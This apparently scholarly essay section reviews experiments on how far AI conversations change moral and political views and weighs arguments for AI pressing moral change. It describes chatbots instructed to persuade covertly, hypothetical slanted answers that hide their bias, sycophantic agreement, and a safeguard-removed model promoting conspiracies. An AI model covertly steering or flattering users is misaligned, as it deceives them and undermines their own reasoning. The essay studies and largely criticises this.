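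Convergence across cultures gives weaker support. Agreement is usually some evidence that a belief is right, and almost every society now condemns slavery. But eugenics also spread across countries. Leonard cites Popenoe's count that by 1933 sterilisation laws covered places with 150 million people, and Sweden sterilised more than 60,000 people between 1941 and 1975. Eugenicists in different countries met at congresses and copied one another's laws, so they did not reach their views independently. Agreement on abolition may not have been independent either, because Britain pressed other countries to end the slave trade. Agreement can also be missing for changes that many people consider progress. In a 2020 Pew survey, 94% of Swedes said society should accept homosexuality, compared with 7% of Nigerians.

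The Blog of the APA describes two ways to deal with such disagreements. The first is a "theory of error", which shows where one side went wrong. For example, someone who condemns gay relationships as unnatural has to explain why many animals have same-sex partners and why dental anaesthesia, which is also unnatural, is acceptable. The second, from the philosopher Nicholas Smyth, looks at the conditions in which people form their views. Support for personal freedom and tolerance is higher where people are secure, educated and well connected to one another. These conditions also help people learn about science and mathematics, and Smyth argues that they probably help with morality too. But the main supporters of eugenics were educated people in some of the world's richest countries, and Sweden, which widely accepts homosexuality, ran one of the largest sterilisation programmes. Education and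 security may improve moral judgement on average, but they don't reliably do so in any one case.

The most demanding test is whether people would still endorse a change if they knew all the relevant facts, including what it was like for everyone affected. Acceptance of interracial marriage passes easily, since the predicted sickly children never appeared. Eugenics seems to fail, because it rested on bad genetics. In Utah, however, correcting the facts did not end eugenic sterilisation. As the genetic case collapsed in the 1940s and 1950s, sterilisation became harder to justify under the state's law. In 1961 legislators removed the requirement to show a hereditary defect and allowed sterilisation of anyone judged unlikely to be a fit parent. The operations continued for more than a decade.

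A defender of the test can answer that Utah's legislators still did not know, or did not care to know, what sterilisation did to its victims. That may be right, but then nobody can be sure that a real population has ever met the test. The nearest practical substitute is to ask people who have lived under both arrangements. Americans tried Prohibition and then repealed it. Hardly any society that abolished slavery has chosen to restore it, and when Napoleon did so in the French colonies, the people he re-enslaved had no say. Asking such people works best for changes they can undo, and the victims of sterilisation could not undo it.

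Together, the tests support the abolition of slavery and the legalisation of interracial marriage more firmly than hindsight alone would. They are less clear about same-sex marriage, because that dispute is partly about what marriage is. They count against eugenics mainly if they take into account the views of the people who were sterilised.

### What a fair sample would look like

To learn how often campaigns against sacred values turn out well, a researcher would have to list them without regard to how they ended. The list could cover every campaign in one country and period that had a national organisation or got a bill before a legislature. For the United States between 1890 and 1920, Leonard's catalogue of reformers includes opponents of immigration, temperance advocates, birth control campaigners, eugenicists, pacifists, settlement house workers and conservationists. Most people today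 would admire some of these causes and reject others. But a historian compiled that catalogue a century later, so petitions, newspapers and legislative records from the time would be a better source for the list.

The list of cases would need to include failed attempts to revise sacred values. Leon found that eight states were considering eugenic marriage or sterilisation bills in the spring of 1927 alone, and a study limited to laws that passed would miss the places where people resisted. The list should leave out campaigns that attacked no sacred value, such as the movement for more beautiful cities. Researchers would have to use evidence from the time to decide which values were sacred. Otherwise, they might classify a value as only a strong preference because people eventually gave it up.

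Judges with different moral views should then rate the outcomes by tests they chose beforehand, and report where they disagreed. Campaigns that copied one another, like the state sterilisation drives, should not count as dozens of separate cases. The judges would also need to wait long enough before rating the outcomes, because in 1925 someone studying recent reforms could have counted both Prohibition and eugenic sterilisation as successes, with the agreement of most educated people.

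## How far AI conversations shift moral and political views

In February 2023, Bai and colleagues reported that AI could persuade people on political issues. A meta-analysis by Huang and Wang that year found that AI was no more persuasive than human communicators on average. By 2026, AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters.

The permissive version of the argument from history assumes that AI can exert the kind of influence that corrected past moral errors. Experiments can test part of this premise without relying on anyone's choice of historical cases. But most concern policy questions or conspiracy theories, and the few on moral questions provide little evidence about values that people refuse to trade.

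### Five minutes on a minor wrong

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied 53 students at the University of Hong Kong. In each of eight rounds, the students read about a minor wrong, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated it from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). They also rated how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved. Then they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and gave both ratings again. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the wrong and tried to change the immorality rating. In the other four, the control rounds, it discussed neutral subjects, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

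If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, for example by mentioning the pressure the wrongdoer was under. If it was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness, for example by raising harms the student had overlooked. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random. The chatbot had instructions to use questions and comparisons, and never to reveal which way it was pushing. Two weeks later, 47 of the students rated the same eight acts again.

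| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 students) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 students) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 students) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row has fewer students because many of them gave no rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness.

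Views about punishment changed less. Right after the conversations, punishment ratings had moved in the chatbot's direction by an average of 13% of their starting value, compared with a 3% rise in the control rounds. Two weeks later the figures were 7% and 4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, when the chatbot had argued for strictness, average punishment ratings rose from 3.23 to 4.25 by the end of the two weeks. When it had argued for leniency, students thought the acts less wrong but did not want significantly less punishment.

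### Why the direction of the push matters

When researchers select people who gave high ratings, those people tend to give lower ones the next time, and people selected for low ratings tend to give higher ones. This is called regression to the mean. Suppose a student's settled view of an act is 5, but a passing mood is equally likely to add or subtract one point each time someone asks. A chatbot argues for leniency if the first answer is 6 and for strictness if it is 4. Even if the chatbot has no effect, the next answer will average 5, which is one point closer to the side the chatbot argued for.

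Because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, regression to the mean would make it look persuasive in both directions. The steady average in the control rounds does not rule this out, because those rounds mixed high and low first ratings, so the falls and rises would largely cancel out.

Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the control ratings at 5 too. Whether the first rating was high or low, ratings changed right after conversations about the act but not right after conversations about something else. This is good evidence that regression did not cause the immediate change. But students in the control rounds never discussed the act, so the comparison can't rule out that five minutes of thinking about the manager with a chatbot that took no side would also have pulled an extreme first rating towards the middle.

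The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Between the second and third ratings, the high ratings in the control rounds fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But the fall in the control rounds also means that part of the change after two weeks would probably have happened without any persuasion. A better test would compare the whole change from the first rating to the last in both conditions. Choosing the direction of persuasion at random, whatever the first rating, would have avoided the problem altogether.

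The students found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally likable and convincing, so the researchers infer that the students did not notice the influence. This is indirect evidence, since people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person.

None of the eight acts involved a sacred value. The others included a man telling his wife that her dinner tastes awful, a father requiring his son to become a pilot, and a player who passes the ball only to his friends. The researchers chose them because people in a pilot survey had rated them near the middle of the scale, which left room for ratings to move in either direction. Those people were also not very sure of their answers, with average confidence between 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9. Someone who holds a value sacred would probably give an extreme rating with certainty. The experiment shows that a chatbot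 can change mild judgements about acts such as favouritism and rudeness for at least a few minutes.

### AI against expert persuaders

Political experiments have been much larger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

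AI moved opinion by about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The human persuaders all did worse:

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

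The debaters included four world champions, and the researchers gave them several advantages. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for a £1,000 prize for the best persuader. For the last row, they also practised against the AI that had beaten them.

AI's lead seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' speed and length, its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

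The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. How often the persuader was wrong was also almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the persuader had made things up.

These results differ from those of Kalla and Broockman's canvassing experiments, in which arguments without stories had no detectable effect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Perhaps facts change views about a policy more easily than feelings about a group of people. If so, we can't infer much from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments about how AI would affect prejudice.

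When the researchers asked the participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and this remaining effect could be due to chance. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. These results suggest that most people move back towards their old view within a year of a single conversation, though not always completely.

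In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading AI models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

In all of these experiments, people had agreed to spend several minutes on a subject the researchers had chosen, but chatbot users normally choose the subject themselves. To test persuasion in that setting, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came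 up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

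This does not mean that openness makes AI more persuasive, because the open conversation guaranteed that the participant would discuss the policy. The covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to raise it, and few people talk to a chatbot about economic policy every day. Teng and colleagues' chatbot was also covert, but its users had to discuss the act for five minutes. Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

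Moral subjects may come up in AI conversations more often than economic policy does, for example when someone asks for advice about a pregnancy or a dying parent. That person would have raised the subject themselves, at a time when the answer mattered to them. An experiment on one economic policy cannot show how far covert influence would shift people's views in such conversations.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models changed people's political views when instructed to argue for a position, but had no detectable effect when they simply provided information. A chatbot that users consult for information may therefore have no effect on their views unless someone tells it to take a side. Outside the laboratory, developers and the companies that deploy the models write a model's instructions.

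### Arguing back

In *From People to Prompts* (2026), Tomaino describes experiments, run with a colleague, in which participants argued back less and were persuaded more when they thought they were talking to an AI. They discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was an AI, but an AI wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's first view. In pilot studies, many people had said that an AI has no real opinions or that its position is fixed, so participants apparently saw little point in trying to change its mind.

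Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments with similar results. People were more receptive to an opposing political message, and less hostile towards the other side, when they believed an AI had written it.

These findings could matter for sacred values. The Israelis and Palestinians questioned by Ginges and colleagues were angry about offers from an opponent. People who do not see a chatbot as an opponent might listen calmly to a proposal that would outrage them if it came from a rival. But an opinion about what time of day to exercise is far from a sacred value, and people may argue with anyone, or anything, that attacks their religion.

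Warning people about a chatbot's persuasive aim does not reliably make it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested several ways for an AI to argue against conspiracy theories. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, but forbidding it to use evidence and counterarguments reduced that effect sharply. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), however, found that disclosing the intention to persuade did reduce persuasion on British policy issues. One group in that experiment saw the chatbot's exact instructions before the conversation and a reminder on the screen throughout. This was much fuller disclosure than people usually get, which may explain the different result. The subject may also matter, since a fact about a conspiracy theory can be worth knowing even if its source is trying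 to persuade.

### Whether truth has an advantage

If AI could persuade people only of true things, letting it press for moral change would be less risky. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either for it or against it. The table shows how belief changed, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the first three experiments:

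| Version of GPT-4o | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the AI was on average no more persuasive when it argued against a theory than when it argued for one, even though fact-checking showed that about nine in ten of the theories were false. Participants also thought the AI made better arguments when promoting a theory than when debunking one. However, very large changes of mind were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Correcting the AI's false claims straight afterwards left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

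Telling the AI to be accurate weakened its case for the theories by about two thirds but left its case against them almost as strong. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the AI, limited to accurate arguments, argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. The AI could still mislead people by picking true facts and leaving out their context.

A fourth experiment used newer models and also asked participants to write a social media post and say how likely they would be to share it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. Across the models, arguing against a theory cut the proportion of people who would publicly support it by 24 points. Arguing for one had little effect on what people would share, which suggests that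 participants were more careful about what they would tell others than about what they believed.

Instructing a chatbot to be accurate would do less to limit moral persuasion. The instruction might have stopped it from repeating the false genetics behind Carrie Buck's sterilisation, but it could still have defended Utah's later sterilisation law using only true statements. Checking the facts in a moral argument doesn't settle how much weight a person's wish to have children should carry.

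### From opinions to actions

People sometimes change their opinion without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. The researchers asked participants to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

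The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were different from those that won the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for winning signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

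This last result suggests that AI can help people take a first step on a view they already hold, which is relevant to the delay Brown described between Britons' disapproval of slavery and their campaign against it. But giving up sugar for years or running a local society is much harder than signing a petition, and AI may not be as good at getting people to do those things.

The debating and canvassing experiments also included a test with real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraiser conversations had a detectable effect on donations.

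### Values people refuse to trade

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), Jordan Sheen's thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada, is the closest test of a sacred value because it covers the sale of kidneys. Sheen had people discuss legal kidney markets or free trade with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, now an old model. The chatbot either weighed consequences, appealed to moral duties, appealed to emotions, or told a story. All four approaches changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes lasted at least a week. Over 18 weeks of follow-up, only the stories had a more durable effect.

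Selling kidneys is a clear example of a taboo trade-off, and a simple chatbot apparently made people more willing to consider it. But surveys by Elias, Lacetera and Macis suggest that not everyone who opposes kidney sales treats the ban as sacred, so a chatbot could shift average opinion by persuading only the more flexible opponents.

Other studies cover moral subjects but don't show whether anyone gave up a sacred value. In *Can AI help reduce prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to discuss transgender rights in terms of each participant's own moral values, a form of reframing. The conversations could shift attitudes, but lasting change was harder to achieve. *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* reports that 101 people were less committed to eating meat after a conversation with ChatGPT-4o. They considered it less necessary and natural, but just as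 normal and enjoyable. A before-and-after comparison alone can't show how much of the change came from the AI's arguments.

Some evidence also suggests that firm convictions resist AI persuasion. *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, a University of Maryland thesis, found that participants' views changed little over their conversations. Its explanation is that short factual rebuttals rarely change beliefs rooted in certainty, moral conviction or party loyalty. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, by contrast, participants had chosen theories they were unsure about.

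No experiment appears to have tested whether an AI conversation can change someone's position on abortion or lead them to give up a religious commitment. There also appears to be no experiment that identified people who reject every exception to a value, as Ginges and colleagues did, and then measured how an AI conversation affected them. In the experiments on behaviour, people were asked for a signature or part of a pound, so the results do not show whether AI could persuade someone to do something they consider forbidden.

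A study of sacred values would have to report its results separately for people who hold the value sacred. Among the Israeli settlers, 46% ruled out giving up land on any terms. If a chatbot moved the other 54% ten points towards compromise and the 46% five points away from it, average support for compromise would rise by about three points (0.54 × 10 − 0.46 × 5 = 3.1). A study that reported only the average would count this as successful persuasion, even though everyone who held the value sacred had become more opposed.

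## The case for letting AI press for moral change

Whether anyone should use AI to change people's moral views is a separate question from whether it can, and depends largely on what the system would do. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to register his refusal to donate his organs, because he believes that the dead should be buried whole. If its policy is to answer when asked, the chatbot explains how to refuse, and gives the case against his belief only if he wants to hear it. If its policy is to raise a challenge openly, it also offers some unprompted reasons to reconsider, which he can examine or ignore. If its policy is to steer without notice, it never discloses that it favours donation. It describes transplants warmly and at length, gives his own tradition's reasons half a sentence, and lets him think he has read a neutral answer.

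The main arguments for letting AI press for moral change do not all support the same policy.

### Systems that mirror their users

Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, argue that machines that make moral decisions or advise on them help keep people's present values in place if they only reflect those values. Companies have a reason to build in the values their users already hold, because people trust such machines more when the judgements match their own. People also like to hand hard moral choices to someone else. Even some non-religious Jews, for example, ask rabbis to settle medical dilemmas. When people hand these choices to a machine that mirrors current norms, campaigners have less chance to influence them. Kenward and Sinclair compare the result to "frozen accidents" in English employment law, where rules that suited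 masters and servants survive because later rules rely on them.

In 1958, when hardly any Americans approved of interracial marriage, a chatbot that reflected majority opinion would have advised Mildred Jeter and Richard Loving not to marry.

A chatbot can also entrench its users' opinions by agreeing with them, even if it gives no moral advice. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that when an AI system chooses information to suit a user's hypothesis, the user becomes more confident but gets no closer to the truth.

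Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, express the worry mathematically. In their model, the values that serve people best change over time, and each person gradually learns from experience. A personal assistant pulls the person back towards its picture of their values, which is always slightly out of date. Let *v* be the speed at which the best-fitting values move, *w* the rate at which the person learns, *α* the strength of the assistant's pull, and *λ* the rate at which it updates its picture. For one person facing steady change, the distance between their values and the best-fitting ones settles at:

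Gap = *v*(*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*)

If *w* is 0.05 and the assistant exerts no pull, the gap is 20*v*. The gap doubles to 40*v* if *α* and *λ* are both 0.1, but falls to 24*v* if the assistant then updates five times as fast with the same pull. If institutions also follow what people already think, the assistants slow the institutions too.

This supports Kenward and Sinclair's fear, but it doesn't support steering. In the model, a weaker pull or faster updating solves the problem without anyone pushing the person towards the new values. The model also counts any lag as a loss, so someone who kept opposing compulsory sterilisation in a society that rewarded support for it would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues make no ethical claims for their model and grant that resisting social change can be morally necessary. They also propose an assistant that weakens its pull as the person falls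 further behind. But to build one, developers would have to measure how far someone's values are from the best ones, and on a disputed moral question they would first have to decide which values are best.

Kenward and Sinclair themselves reject the idea of programming machines with more progressive values. They think people can sometimes recognise progress, such as a change in values that makes catastrophic suffering much less likely without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. But many sets of values could meet that standard. Engineers who choose one of them impose their own outlook, without the claim to some democratic backing that they would have if they reflected prevailing norms.

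They also expected people to resent moral advice from machines, and machines to persuade poorly because they could offer little except sensible reasons. The second prediction now looks wrong, given AI's success against champion debaters. The objection about legitimacy still stands, and it is more serious now that the machines are persuasive.

A defender can reply that a system could challenge its users without favouring any set of values, by giving everyone the best objection to whatever they believe. The man with the donor form would hear the case for donation, and an enthusiastic donor would hear Shewmon's case against brain death. This would counteract the entrenchment caused by constant agreement. It would also unsettle people whose convictions are sound, such as those who reject torture without exception, and many users would find it tiresome. But they could see what the system was doing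 and tell it to stop. The danger of entrenchment is therefore a good reason for a system to answer fully when asked, and a fair reason for it to raise challenges unprompted if it does so openly.

### Learning the direction of change

Developers could also aim at the values of the future. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tests for this idea. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, almost all of it in English. They trained a small and a large version of Llama 3, Meta's openly available model, on the text of each century. The 18 models stand in for the people of nine centuries. Each model's answers to thousands of moral questions give a profile of 19 numbers, covering matters such as loyalty and fairness.

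The aim is to train an assistant as the centuries pass. At each step, that century's model chooses between pairs of answers to moral questions, and the assistant learns from the choices. A "lifelong" method repeats this every century to keep the assistant current. An "extrapolative" method trains the assistant on predicted choices instead. Suppose an answer scores −1 in one century because that century's model rejects it, and +1 in the next because the new model accepts it. A straight line through these two points reaches +3 a century later, so the method gives that answer three times the usual weight in training. A more elaborate version fits a curve to three centuries and predicts two centuries ahead.

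There were three tests. The first measured how closely the assistant's profile matched the current century's, and the second gave credit for matching later centuries. In the third, the stand-in for humanity learned from the assistant as well as from the next century's model, and the score showed how far it moved along the historical path. The table gives the best result for each type of method, using the small models:

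| Test | Full marks | Best lifelong method | Best extrapolative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following current values | 8 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Predicting later values | 45 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| Influencing each other | 45 | 38.6 | 39.0 |

A method that makes no predictions scored best on the prediction test. Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory and acknowledge that the models reflect historical values only weakly. When asked about God and the king, their thirteenth-century model produced the answer that many monarchies regard the king as God's appointee, which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval subject. Prediction may have added so little because the nine models reflect similar values, so that an assistant that matches one century also comes close to matching the next.

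Better forecasts would still not show which changes are right. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but they call closeness to later centuries a "measure of progress", which assumes that later values are better. If closeness were measured to later decades instead, an assistant in 1900 would have scored well for predicting that compulsory sterilisation would become popular. The assumption looks safer than it is because people mostly remember the changes that turned out well. Past revisions of values once held as certain are a reason to keep today's values open to revision, but they don't show what should replace them.

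Qiu and colleagues also point out that extrapolation cannot easily produce new moral concepts, which seem to have driven much past progress. They suggest AI could help people with moral philosophy instead. The AI's role would then be closer to answering when asked, since people could examine its reasoning and reject it.

### How values could lock in without anyone steering

Tianyi Qiu, who led ProgressGym, went on to study how value lock-in might happen by accident. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which developers train a model on what users believe, and users then hear their own beliefs repeated and mistake them for independent confirmation. In the mathematical version, each user estimates an unknown quantity from noisy evidence and from what the AI reports. The whole group becomes confident of a false answer if the number of users, multiplied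 by the AI's trust in them and by their trust in the AI, is above 1. With 100 users, this happens if each side gives the other's reports slightly more than a tenth of the weight it gives its own.

In simulations, 100 AI agents with different opinions repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had learned its views from them. On all four topics, the agents converged near one extreme.

The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu, He and colleagues analysed a year of conversations from 167,062 people who used ChatGPT through another website. The range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages narrowed over time for GPT-4 but widened for GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could examine, though they are not certain why. They measured only which ideas appeared in messages, so the results can't show whether users came to believe the same things.

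Even if this loop exists, steering would not break it. Users would repeat the slanted answers, developers would train the next model on those conversations, and the developers' own preference would then look like public opinion. Tomašev and colleagues find a similar danger in a version of their model where developers add their own values, which made groups with different outlooks more alike even when the groups had little influence on one another. Someone who fears lock-in therefore has a reason to oppose steering as well as flattery.

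### Influence short of argument

A second defence of pressing is that people can legitimately influence one another without arguing. Ivanković and Kudlek (2025), in *Nudges, norms and moral progress*, apply this to nudges that benefit other people. Critics worry that someone who responds to a nudge does the right thing without appreciating the moral reasons for it. Ivanković and Kudlek give the example of George, who could accompany an anxious friend to the doctor for her sake, or only because he wants to read his novel in the waiting room. They reply that acting well doesn't always require thinking about moral reasons. Most people refrain from killing without ever considering the reasons against it. Nudges can also help the many people who fail to act on values they already hold.

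In their view, a nudge is compatible with moral progress if it improves people's conduct without making their moral reasoning or beliefs worse. To meet that standard, it should satisfy three conditions:

1. People can easily resist it.
2. It does not obscure the moral reasons for acting.
3. It saves people's limited attention for questions that need it.

They are reluctant to accept trade-offs. They would not count a nudge as clear progress if it greatly increased donations to charity but slightly weakened people's grasp of why they should give.

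A canteen that serves a vegetarian meal unless the diner asks for meat can satisfy all three conditions. Asking takes a few seconds, diners who notice the default can guess the reason for it, and nobody has to deliberate every lunchtime. Defaults that people don't notice are more doubtful cases, and Ivanković and Kudlek find it odd to speak of progress when people fail to act and hardly think about the reasons. They still cite donation defaults as a nudge that dramatically increased organ donation, but before-and-after studies do not support that claim.

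A chatbot that slants its answers does much worse. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that an answer's level of detail and how confidently the AI words it can subtly affect which side users take and how strongly. The chatbot could therefore push the man with the donor form towards donation without writing anything false. He could resist if he noticed the slant, but he has no balanced answer to compare it with. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "trust trap", in which people keep relying on an assistant because it seems to share their values, even when it serves them badly. Someone in this trap has little reason to look for a slant.

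The slanted answer also obscures moral reasons by making those on one side look weak. It saves him attention, but Ivanković and Kudlek want people to give less attention to settled duties so that they can give more to contested questions like his. According to *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who adopt an AI system's reasons as their own may reflect less critically, and their moral commitments may eventually drift.

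In reply to the general worry about reasoning, Ivanković and Kudlek argue that people already act under the influence of biases, and that a nudge need not make their reasoning any worse. This reply works for the canteen, which has to serve something to people who express no preference, but not for the chatbot, whose developers could have made it give a fairer answer.

Their argument does support steering that the user requests. Someone who wants to eat less meat could tell an assistant to list vegetarian recipes first, so that she need not remember her reasons at every meal. She has chosen the direction and can change it whenever she likes.

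The defence has two further limits when the target is a sacred value. First, Ivanković and Kudlek assume that people agree on the moral aim and ask only whether a nudge is an acceptable way to pursue it, but people who disagree about marriage or the treatment of dead bodies do not share an aim. Second, Ivanković and Kudlek concede that nudges would be hard to call progressive if they strengthened social norms into taboos. They accept some rigidity where the alternative is serious harm, as with slavery, but by their standard a campaign that replaced one unquestionable value with another could be hard to call progressive.

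### The cost of waiting

Another argument comes from the debate over moral enhancement, the use of technology to strengthen traits such as empathy and cooperation. Buchanan and Powell argue that human morality is flexible enough to make ordinary moral progress a better route than biomedical enhancement, and the abolition of slavery is one of their main examples. Some defenders of enhancement reply that abolition shows how slow and violent ordinary progress can be, since American slavery ended only after a civil war. If some technology had helped slaveholders see enslaved people as their equals, slavery might have ended sooner and without the war.

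These defenders want to keep using ordinary methods. But they argue that nobody knows whether those methods will be enough to prevent disasters such as nuclear war, so rejecting technological help in advance would be unwise. They have biomedical treatments in mind, but the same reasoning applies to persuasive AI.

The weakness of the slavery example is its assumption that abolitionists would control the technology. Slaveholders in the American South were richer and more powerful than the abolitionists, and could have used the same technology to make more people accept slavery. A tool that speeds up good revisions can also speed up bad ones. Catholics defeated some sterilisation bills because they had time to organise. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that print changed public opinion over generations and left a partial record, while language models influence people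 within months or years, mostly in private. Critics may therefore have less time to spot a mistake and less evidence of it.

A defender can reply that caution also harms people, and that those who recommend it are seldom the ones harmed. Slaveholders could print pamphlets too, but that was no reason for abolitionists to stop printing theirs. This is a strong argument for letting AI challenge values openly. Answering only when asked might not be enough, since people who benefit from a mistaken value are unlikely to ask what is wrong with it.

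Of all these arguments, the harm done by waiting comes closest to justifying steering people without telling them. Slaveholders who refused to listen to abolitionists would hardly have volunteered for a treatment that made them agree, so the technology would have had to be compulsory or secret. If secret influence had ended slavery in 1850 without a war, few people today would condemn it. But the example assumes that slavery is wrong, that the technology works, and that no open method would do as well. Developers who steer people on a disputed value today cannot assume any of this. The evidence so far also doesn't suggest that secrecy makes AI more persuasive, since covert persuasion had little effect in the experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla.

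AI could also shorten the wait by helping campaigners find and translate the testimony of people whom a practice harms, or prepare answers to the usual objections. Opponents could then read and reply to what the campaigners published.

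## How AI influence differs from past moral movements

According to the cautionary version of the argument from history, past moral movements had safeguards that AI influence would lack, such as a chance for opponents to read and reply. The past cases only partly support this. Planters could answer the abolitionists, but in North America doctors and lawyers mostly settled the definition of death among themselves, and the US government used coercion to end the Latter-day Saints' plural marriage. The safeguards were strongest in the campaigns against slavery and for same-sex marriage, so these campaigns are the best support for caution about an AI system that hundreds of millions of people use.

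### Who starts the change, and who takes part

The people who began the British campaign against the slave trade had little power and had to recruit supporters before they could reach a wider public. American gay rights groups also started out much weaker than their opponents. Having to recruit supporters was a rough test of a cause, because a cause that attracted no volunteers did not spread. The test did not reliably screen out bad ideas, since eugenicists attracted supporters too.

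A few employees could alter an AI model's training or instructions, and the new moral message would reach every user even if hardly anyone outside the company agreed with it. The company might not even intend the change, since a slant can come from the training data or from the people who rate the model's answers.

People harmed by a practice took part in most of the admired revisions, though often less than they should have. Olaudah Equiano published his life story, Mildred Loving wrote to the attorney general, and gay volunteers told their stories on voters' doorsteps. A chatbot could give users more such testimony than any campaign has, but its developers would influence which witnesses users heard. A chatbot also could not replace the kind of resistance Anderson describes, because a machine speaking for wronged people does not force anyone to deal with them.

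### Whether opponents can see it and answer

When Thomas Clarkson's committee published the diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, planters could see the same picture as the public and dispute it. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so people who would dispute the moral claims made in them may not know about those claims.

Koralus (2025) argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that personalisation makes this problem worse. People who dislike a health warning on sugary drinks can object to it together, because they have all seen it. If an AI system shows the warning to only some people, they no longer have a shared experience to argue about. In the extreme case, everyone gets a different nudge, and the public sees only a general notice that the system may contain nudges. Koralus thinks such a notice would be about as useful as website cookie banners.

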